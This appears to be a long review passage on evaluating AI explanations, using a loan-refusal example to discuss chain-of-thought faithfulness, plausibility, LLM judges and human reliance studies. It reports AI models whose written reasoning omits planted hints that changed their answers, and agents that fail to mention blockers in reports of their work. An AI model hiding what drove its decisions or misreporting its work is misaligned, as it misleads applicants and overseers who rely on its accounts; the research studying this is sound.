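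Suppose the lender runs 1,000 old applications through its language model, which writes its reasoning and then a decision. The lender then adds the line "The branch manager would turn this one down" to every file and runs them all again.

| | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved without the manager's note | 600 |
| Of those, refused once the note is in the file | 150 |
| Of those, the reasoning says that the note counted | 45 |

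The reasoning mentions the note in 45 of 150 cases, or 30%. In the other 105, it cites missed payments, card balances or other entries in the file. Those entries may all be accurate, but the model had approved the same people on the same records. The test excludes the 400 applications that the model refused from the start. The applicant with the delinquency could well be among them, in which case the test would provide no evidence about that refusal.

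The 30% also depends on how the lender counts. Language models often give different answers when run again on the same input. If a second run without the note turned 20 of the 600 approvals into refusals, then about 20 of the 150 changes probably had nothing to do with the manager, and the rate is closer to 45 in 130, or 35%. The rate would also change if the reasoning in 15 of the 105 cases mentioned the note but dismissed it as irrelevant. A tester who counted any mention would report 60 in 150, or 40%, but would be counting false statements as accurate explanations. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites similar cases, in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question but gave answers that depended on one.

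### Results from 2023 to 2026

The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. As one hint, they put the correct option in the same position in every multiple-choice example they gave the models. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and did not mention the pattern.

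Those models are now very old, and neither had the training that reasoning models receive. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested reasoning models. Barez and colleagues report that when the hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

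Chua and Evans obtained a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned the hint 59% of the time in their test. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, mentioned it only 7% of the time. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help a good deal, though R1 still left out the hint in 41% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that Chua and Evans used only one collection of exam questions and only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Since R1's rate was 39% in one test and 59% in another, neither number should be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

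Newer studies still find this problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* ran more than 9,000 test cases on 11 models and found that they almost never mentioned the hints unprompted. When the researchers asked directly, the models said they had noticed them. This is weak evidence that they noticed the hints while answering the original question. The hint is still in the text when the model answers the follow-up question, so a "yes" may show only that the model can find it there. The "yes" is also a self-explanation, so its accuracy is in question too.

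When the same study required models to report hints, they reported some that did not exist. If a lender told its model to disclose any outside influence, the model might mention the manager's note every time, even in files without one. Anyone who uses the hint test to judge such an instruction also needs to run it on questions without hints. Otherwise, a model that always claims to have followed a hint will get a perfect score.

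How faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects a hint also depends on where and how the hint is delivered, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026). If the lender tests its model with a note in the applicant's file, it should not assume that the model would disclose the same preference as readily if it were in the standing instructions.

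### Omitted hints and unplanted influences

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text about a very large computation has to leave things out. On this view, a disclosure rate of 30% does not mean that 70% of the explanations are false. When Zaman and Srivastava let models generate more text, the proportion of explanations that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings, so at least some omissions seem to come from a lack of room.

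Their distinction makes sense for the 105 refusals whose reasoning left out the manager's note. The note may have led the model to focus on a missed payment and overlook a steady income. The written steps would then have contributed to the refusal, even though they don't mention what prompted them. But the applicant would still be misled, because the note turned an approval into a refusal. The reasoning is accurate as a list of some considerations that played a part, but not as an explanation of why the lender refused, which is how most readers would take it.

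A high disclosure rate covers only the influences that testers planted and knew to look for. A model that reliably mentions a manager's note might never mention that it treats applicants from one postcode more harshly, and no one would think to check its reasoning for that. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, a lender could ask whether one applicant is a safer borrower than another, then swap the names. If the model answers "yes" both times, once because income matters most and once because savings do, something other than the stated principle is affecting at least one answer, though the method does not identify what. They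 found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

They also found errors that a model corrects without comment. In an example Barez and colleagues use to illustrate this, the model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, but a few lines later it uses 13 for that side and gets the right perimeter. Someone following the written steps would have got a different answer. A hint test would miss this because there is no hint and the answer is correct.

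All of these tests compare text that the model produces. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how it works inside. Inconsistent outputs can still prove that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but consistent outputs are harder to interpret, because a model could learn to mention every hint without reasoning any more accurately about the rest of the file.

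### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its reasoning must be sound. The answer must depend on that reasoning, so that replacing a statement with its opposite would change the answer. The steps must also include all the relevant causes of the answer, although they need not match the model's internal computation one to one.

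The first condition is stricter than the usual meaning of faithfulness, since it rules out reasoning that openly shows the mistake behind a bad decision. But Barez and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the first condition, because the models' reasoning in the hint experiments fails the third, and the experiments with deleted steps raise doubts about whether such reasoning meets the second.

Barez and colleagues also argue that the problem may be built into the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes information along many paths at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence. When a model divides 24 by 3, it may recall the answer, place the numbers in the multiplication table for 8 and compute the quotient, all in parallel. An account of long division would cover at most one of these. They acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from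 smaller models and may not carry over fully to larger ones. Attempts to train models to give the reasons that caused their answers have had partial success at best. Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent explanations during training, but on complex problems the models often reverted to plausible reasons that had not caused the answer.

Many researchers nonetheless use chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain-of-thought presented it as a way to make models interpretable. The proportion was higher in medicine (16 of 42) and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27), where a misleading explanation could do serious harm.

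One defence of the practice is that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases, then justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can check the textbook argument and act on it. A loan officer could likewise check the model's stated reasons against the file and decide whether they justify a refusal. This is a good use of the text, but it doesn't show whether the model acted on those reasons. If the model had followed the manager's note, the officer would find the missed payment in the file, agree that it was a reason for concern, and never discover the note.

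METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value. It asks the narrower question of whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR suggests thinking of the reasoning less as a story about how the model thinks and more as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning. A person's rough notes for a long calculation are also an incomplete record of their thoughts, but they are informative because the person needed them to do the calculation.

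This predicts that reasoning should be most revealing when the model cannot do the task without writing out steps. METR repeated Anthropic's experiments with changes and found that when using the clue took complex reasoning, the written steps were almost always faithful about it. The low rates of faithfulness in the original experiments may partly reflect how easy the clues were to use, since a model can copy "the answer is C" without working anything out. METR also built a detector that identified the use of a clue with high accuracy, even where the reasoning was unfaithful.

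Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could add meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer. Writing something before the answer can therefore help a model even if the content is irrelevant. To find out whether the content matters, a tester has to change it and see whether the answer changes too. Barez and colleagues recommend such checks, and grant that reasoning steps that pass them give partial insight into the decision even if they omit other influences.

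The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different uses. In a loan application, a model might need written steps to add up irregular income from thirty bank statements, and an officer could learn a lot from reading them. But the model can follow a manager's note, or react to a name or an address, without writing any steps. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment would most want to know about these simple influences. METR's results are therefore more reassuring to a developer watching for an elaborate plan than to that applicant.

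### What models leave out of reports on their own work

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and then report what they did. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is unimpressed by the stable scores, arguing that evaluations tend to become more misleading as models improve and that the challenge grows.

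An omission of this kind could matter as much to the loan applicant as a hidden hint. Suppose the applicant disputes the missed payment and the lender asks an agent to check it against a bank statement. The agent can't open the statement, but it recommends refusal because of the missed payment and doesn't mention the failed check. It may have accurately stated the reason for its recommendation, but the officer will assume that someone has confirmed the payment was missed.

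Such omissions are easier to detect than hidden influences on an answer. A log of the agent's actions shows whether the file opened, so a tester can check the report against the log without having to infer what happened inside the model. OpenAI found that extra instructions substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent. A lender could also try adding instructions, but given the false reports in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, it would be wise to include some statements that open normally and check that the agent doesn't report trouble with them.

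## Plausibility and understanding: whether an explanation convinces and whether it teaches

Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people. A loan applicant who reads a refusal letter has no access to the model behind it, and a loan officer seldom has time to check, so both can only judge whether the explanation makes sense to them. User studies measure plausibility with ratings, often alongside questions about whether people feel they understand the system. Some studies also test whether people can predict what the system will do. The results can differ widely, because someone may find a refusal letter sensible and feel they understand the lender's model, but still be unable to predict whom it would approve.

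### Convincing reasons and true ones

The letter about "employment stability" is convincing because an unsteady income is a good reason to doubt that someone will repay, but the model never used employment stability. The applicant's recent inquiries did add 2.5 points to the score, nearly as many as the 3 points for the missed payment, though this may look absurd to an applicant who asked several lenders for quotes to find the best rate. It's also true that the high card balances would have added nothing if the applicant's credit history had been longer, which sounds just as odd. People who rate reasons by how sensible they seem could easily prefer the false reason to the true ones.

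*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that being faithful and being convincing are separate properties. It starts with an explanation that is both, keeps the wording, and replaces the system it describes with one that works differently. The explanation is as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful. The reverse could happen in the loan example. If the lender switched to a model that relied on job tenure, the employment letter would become faithful with no change to its wording. A single score therefore cannot represent both properties.

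### What researchers ask people

The table gives a sample item for each kind of measurement. The first comes from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), and the second from a satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The other items apply common types of question to the loan.

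| What the item measures | Sample item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "Is the provided explanation plausible?" | None, as it asks for an opinion |
| Perceived understanding | "I understand this explanation of how the tool works." | None, as it asks for a feeling |
| Comprehension of the explanation | Which factor had the largest share in the applicant's score? | The delinquency |
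| Prediction of a new case | Another applicant has a long history, high card use, one missed payment and no recent inquiries. Will the lender approve? | Yes (the score is −5) |
| Prediction of a change | Would the lender have approved the original applicant without the recent inquiries? | No (the score is −1) |

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. They drafted nine statements on qualities such as detail, completeness and usefulness, and asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which ones were essential. Answers to the statements correlated well with one another. To check whether the scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones, they had eight volunteers rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good versions averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30, a large gap but only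 marginally significant with so few people. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so a reader could often see that something was wrong. The employment letter has no such visible flaws, so this test gives little reason to expect that it would score low on the scale.

Comprehension questions have right answers, but they test whether someone has read the explanation correctly, which is less than understanding the model. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a fictional applicant for a higher credit card limit. All nine could identify the largest factors from a feature attribution, but four wrongly thought it also showed whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. When shown a counterfactual explanation, seven assumed that the inputs it changed were the most important ones. In the loan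 example, that mistake would make card use the leading factor, although its Shapley share is only 2 of the 9.5 points.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details of the method that they leave out. Showing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct the mistakes, and some participants thought a second explanation confirmed their misreading of the first. In a later study with 316 people, a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not show, and then supplied one that could, made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. A good comprehension test therefore needs some questions that can't be answered from the explanation, with that as the correct response.

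Prediction tasks come closest to testing knowledge of the system, though they need a suitable baseline. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants, a participant who answers "refuse" every time will be right 80% of the time. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. They cite an older experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite having incorrect beliefs about how it worked.

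### Feeling that one understands

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured perceived and tested understanding in the same people. They showed 200 participants curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a short peak or valley hidden among random fluctuations of similar size, and a heat map highlighted that stretch. No real AI was involved, so the researchers knew the correct explanation and could make it worse by a set amount. They shifted the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

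With fully correct heat maps, participants got 69% of the predictions right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 62.5% when the heat maps were 85% correct, 54% at 70% correctness and 52.5% at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, and going from 55% to 70% brought no meaningful improvement. A developer could therefore make an explanation noticeably more faithful without helping people understand the model. Fully correct heat maps also didn't help everyone, since some participants who saw them predicted very well while others stayed close to chance.

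At the 70% and 55% levels, nobody got more than 75% of the predictions right. After the test, participants rated the explanations, including how well they felt they understood. These ratings were related to prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a problem for questionnaires, because evaluators most need a warning when an explanation is flawed. The prediction test had limits too, since some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Participants also had no prior ideas about the curves, whereas loan applicants have ideas about credit that could help or mislead them.

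Studies that measure only feelings therefore support narrow conclusions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts produced by explanation methods, with and without text from a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by about 0.35 points and perceived trust by about 0.26, but these ratings don't measure whether it made people better at predicting what the models being explained would do.

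### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no information. The term goes back to experiments by Langer and colleagues in 1978, in which people accepted empty excuses for small inconveniences. A lender might write, "We refused your application because your credit profile did not meet our lending criteria." This is true, and some applicants may find it reasonable, but they learn from it only that the lender refused.

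*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared such explanations with informative ones. In the study, 189 Americans chose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lives. Participants saw each person's marital status, age, lifespan and basic benefit. The correct answers came from a public calculator. Participants completed ten practice scenarios, seeing the best ages after each, and then ten test scenarios with a bonus for accuracy.

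During practice, one group of 63 received no explanations. A second group of 63 received placebic ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The remaining 63 received "actionable" explanations, which gave a usable rule. For the same scenario, the rule was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Nobody received explanations during the test.

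| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The group given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the group given placebic (empty) ones, and earned larger bonuses than both other groups. It also made smaller errors than the group given no explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the evidence that actionable explanations are better than none is weaker than the evidence that they are better than placebic ones. The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations.

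In a survey after the test, the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that had given the explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Two of the three statements used to measure this were about enjoying the agent, not learning from it. Responses to three further statements about how much the explanations had helped established neither a difference between the two groups nor equality. The researchers had also expected placebic explanations to leave people more satisfied than no explanations, but satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

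People who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice (correlation with error −0.39) and to rate the explanations as more helpful (−0.32). Shymanski and colleagues infer that such ratings depend more on how well people did than on which explanations they saw. If that holds for lending, a lender's letters could get better ratings in a survey of applicants just because more of the respondents had received loans.

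### Automatic scores and human ratings

Developers often score explanations by formula and assume people would agree with the scores. Liedeker and colleagues tested that assumption with 85 counterfactual explanations, which they generated for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by level of obesity, and patients by whether they had heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 explanations on a four-point scale, answering five questions about whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

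The researchers then calculated seven standard measures for the same explanations. Sparsity is the number of inputs that change, and completeness is the share of the most important inputs' total SHAP value that comes from the inputs that change. These two measures can conflict. In the loan example, one explanation is that low card use would have led to approval. It changes only one input, the fewest possible, but its completeness is 2 out of 9.5, or 21%.

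Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven measures, the trust score, correlated significantly with the average of the five ratings. This score compares how close the altered case is to real cases of its new class with how close it is to real cases of other classes, and does not measure people's trust. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect, and the other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1. The correlations also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, while for obesity most correlations were positive. For heart disease, none was significant.

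Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity. The direction of these preferences is less certain than the difference between them, because the rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no") and the paper doesn't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. The samples were also too small to detect anything but large effects within a single dataset.

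Combining the measures did not solve the problem. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind predicted the ratings worse than always guessing the mean. The best combination for predicting satisfaction in the heart disease data used three measures and accounted for a third of the variation. Adding more measures made the predictions worse.

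These results are a good reason not to present such measures as substitutes for human opinion, but they don't prove that the measures are useless. Participants often disagreed, and the combined rating included a question about the prediction, so it mixed the quality of the decision with the quality of the explanation. A counterfactual that changes one input may still be useful, even if raters find it unsatisfying, because the applicant can act on it.

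### Language models as judges

Many developers now have a language model rate explanations instead of people. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those at large technology companies said that automated judges were almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text, because collecting human ratings took too long. They also found the scores hard to interpret, and one participant called making sense of them "the most important issue."

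In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of such a judge on explanations of this kind. They gave explanations produced by SHAP, LIME and three other methods to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, along with a short description of the task and the model being explained. The judge was told to play a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. It rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including simplicity, clarity, actionability and faithfulness, and justified each rating in a sentence. For actionability, it rated how much the explanation would help the reader "take the right next step".

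To compare the judge with people, the researchers had 48 participants rate explanations for one task, predicting whether a telephone customer would leave. Four of these explanations were text only, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings across the eight qualities. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones was 0.69. The judge's ratings differed by 0.87 points on average and were slightly more favorable overall.

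The figure of 0.69 pools different qualities, which can make agreement look stronger than it is. If people and the judge both rate most explanations high on clarity and low on transparency, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. A lender choosing between two letters needs agreement on a single quality. The correlations for single qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where the judge nearly reversed the human order. The correlation for trust calibration (whether the explanation helps people trust the model to the right degree) was 0.2. Each of these rests on only four explanations, so chance could account for much of the range, and the high values are no more reliable than the low ones. The comparison also averaged the judge's four roles, so it doesn't show whether the simulated end user resembles real ones.

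A more basic problem with the faithfulness ratings is that the judge was asked how closely the explanation reflected "the real reasoning of the ML model" but could not run that model. It knew the model's type, the explanation method and, for explanations of single cases, the prediction and some of the inputs. Its ratings barely correlated (−0.13) with a test that removed the top-ranked inputs and measured the effect on the output. They correlated strongly (up to 0.75) with how stable an explanation was when the input changed slightly, but the researchers note that this may be partly because SHAP scored higher on both. The judge may be rating the general reputations of SHAP, which scored highest for faithfulness, and LIME, which scored lowest. A stronger judge model with the same information would have the same problem.

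Adding a chart to the text also raised the scores on all eight qualities, including faithfulness, though charting attributions doesn't make them any truer. The judges did not always agree. On overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's and at 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's, while Claude's and Mistral's ratings were uncorrelated.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their judge as a way to screen large numbers of explanations before people examine some of them. This is reasonable for qualities such as clarity, provided someone has checked the judge against readers of the same kind of explanation. One professor interviewed by Hossain and colleagues described doing roughly this, collecting human ratings for a small part of the data and comparing them with the automatic scores. A lender who wants to assess faithfulness would do better to test the model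 directly.

### When a score becomes a target

Even a score that agrees with people at first may stop doing so once developers try to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose a lender finds that applicants prefer letters with fewer reasons, and starts rewarding its developers for short ones. At first they cut repetition and minor factors, and the letters improve. Then they replace the delinquency, the inquiries and the card balance with the single reason "credit profile", which earns a perfect score but teaches the applicant nothing. A lender that used GPT-5.4 as its judge could raise its scores with even less effort by adding charts.

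Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select sentences as supporting evidence. The leaderboard ranked systems by how closely their answers and sentences matched those chosen by people. For the study, 75 crowdworkers rated the output of ten of these systems and five artificial ones built for comparison. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. When the researchers grouped the submissions by date, the correlation between the ranking score and the ratings fell from moderately positive in earlier groups to slight, and sometimes negative, in later ones. Other differences between earlier and later entries could have contributed, since the study had few systems and only five raters for each. The researchers suggest that using several scores might have slowed the decline,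 and they want human evaluation to continue even where a score has proved reliable.

### The case for plausibility

A lender could send the applicant the complete model and all 24 orders behind the Shapley values. This explanation would be almost as faithful as possible, but few applicants could use it. Schuff and colleagues give the simpler example of a perfect explanation in Spanish for someone who reads only English. They also argue that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. But popularity alone is a poor guide. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted one of two decision aids but performed better with the other.

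Plausibility is most useful for choosing among explanations that are already faithful. A lender can truthfully write that a short credit history and high card use interact to add 4 points of log-odds, or that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's card use had been lower. Most applicants would find the second statement easier to follow, and the lender could check this by asking them to predict what would happen if they paid down their cards.

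A faithful explanation can be valuable even if it strikes people as absurd. A loan officer who objects to how much weight the model gives credit inquiries may have found a fault in the model, or may not know of a real pattern in the repayment records. Someone can check those records to find out which.

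## Trust and reliance: whether explanations help people decide

A loan officer can find an explanation convincing, understand it correctly and still approve the wrong people, so evaluators have to look at decisions to find out whether explanations improve them. Many have instead asked users how much they trust the system, assuming that people who trust a system will use it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review the research in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

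### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job under the conditions in which people use it. Reliance is behaviour, which researchers measure by what people do with the system's advice. Any of the three can change without the others. A loan officer who distrusts the lender's model may follow it anyway because overruling it means writing a report, while a colleague who admires the model may ignore it in a case that seems obvious. Neither attitude changes the model's accuracy.

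Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate model will make few mistakes, but Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate, because the officer is merely complying. The difference may not matter to the lender until the model starts making mistakes that an attentive officer would have caught.

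### One hundred applications

Suppose the lender tests its officers on 100 old applications for which it knows the right decision. Each officer decides a case alone, sees the AI's recommendation to approve or refuse, and then gives a final answer. One group sees only the recommendation, while an equally skilled group also sees an explanation. The table shows a typical officer from each group, assuming officers keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

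| Officer's first answer | AI's advice | Applications | Right in the end with advice only | Right in the end with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 11 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 79 |

After the test, the officers rate their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale. The average is 4.2 in the group without explanations and 5.4 in the group with them. The officers who saw explanations made two more mistakes, even though the explanations are a success if judged by trust.

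Two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, show what happened:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice / all cases that start with a wrong answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases that start with a right answer and wrong advice

Explanations raised relative AI reliance, with officers correcting 15 of 18 mistakes (83%) instead of 11 (61%). But they also lowered relative self-reliance, with officers keeping only 2 of 12 right answers (17%) instead of 8 (67%). This could happen if the explanations listed genuine entries from each file, which would make wrong advice look as careful as correct advice.

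The two rates don't determine whether decisions improve, because that also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a better model had been right in 27 of the 30 disagreements, instead of 18. With the same two rates, the officers would have ended up right in 18.5 of the 30 cases on average without explanations, and in 23 with them. The same explanations, with the same effect on behaviour, would then have been a clear benefit. (Copying the model every time would have been better still, with 27.)

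An older measure, which 10 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used, ignores the officer's first answer and counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. In the example, that includes the eight applications the officer had already got wrong alone, even though the AI did not cause those mistakes. The newer rates exclude those eight, along with the 62 that the officer and the AI both got right from the start.

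A practical drawback of the newer rates is that they require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. At work, an officer may well see the score as soon as the file opens. Making people think first is also one of the methods that Raees and Papangelis list for improving reliance, so a test that includes this step may overstate how well people rely on advice in everyday use. Twenty of the studies also recruited lay people or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI.

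### What the pooled experiments found

Three analyses combine the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27 articles to compare people given AI advice with explanations to people given the advice without explanations and to people given no help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked which of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments had given participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each case.

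All three report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the condition named first in the table did better.

| Analysis | Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
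| Haag | Advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Berger and colleagues | People with AI and explanations but no feedback, against the better of the two alone | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Berger and colleagues | People with AI, explanations and feedback, against the better of the two alone | 0.3 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

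AI therefore usually helped people, but on average the results would have been better if whichever was better at the task, the people or the AI, had done it alone. The officers who saw explanations fit this pattern. They were right 79 times, compared with 74 on their own and 80 for the AI.

The average combines very different results across tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are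 also good at judging when to trust their own opinion, which would explain both results. If they are right, better AI will make people the weaker partner in more tasks, without making such teams better than the AI alone.

Results were worse for decisions among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan (g = −0.27), than for creating things such as text or images (g = 0.19, with an interval that includes zero). Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about explanations, because the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

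Haag's analysis is a more direct test because it compares groups only within the same study. Its 0.52 is weak evidence about explanations, because people who got them also got the AI's advice. The relevant figure is 0.09, from 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. A g of 0.52 corresponds to 64%.

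Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or excluding participants after the experiment had begun. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies (not statistically significant), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. The effect also did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These results give no evidence that counterfactuals help an officer more than attributions do, although counterfactuals may be more useful to an applicant.

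Despite these averages, explanations may still help in particular conditions, and Berger and colleagues think that experimenters have neglected one of them, feedback. People can learn when an AI is reliable only if they find out when it was wrong. In the typical experiment, participants had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback. Explanations were associated with a loss when there was no feedback and a possible gain when there was some. In experiments without explanations, feedback made little difference.

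It makes sense that explanations and outcomes would work together. A loan officer who sees that the AI refused an applicant because of recent credit inquiries, and later learns that the applicant would have repaid, can start to doubt other refusals made for that reason. The officer needs the outcome to know that the AI made a mistake, and the explanation to know which kind of refusal to doubt.

But the gain is based on only 24 of the 370 results, and none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Some other difference between the experiments with and without feedback may explain the gain, although the pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time. They also warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder, which is a serious limitation for lenders because a loan officer may wait years to find out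 whether a borrower repays.

### Explanations in the clinic

Most participants in these experiments had no professional stake in the task, but Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a system on clinicians. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images alone, then 65 with the model's estimate, and then 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with training images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others of 30 weeks.

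| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |

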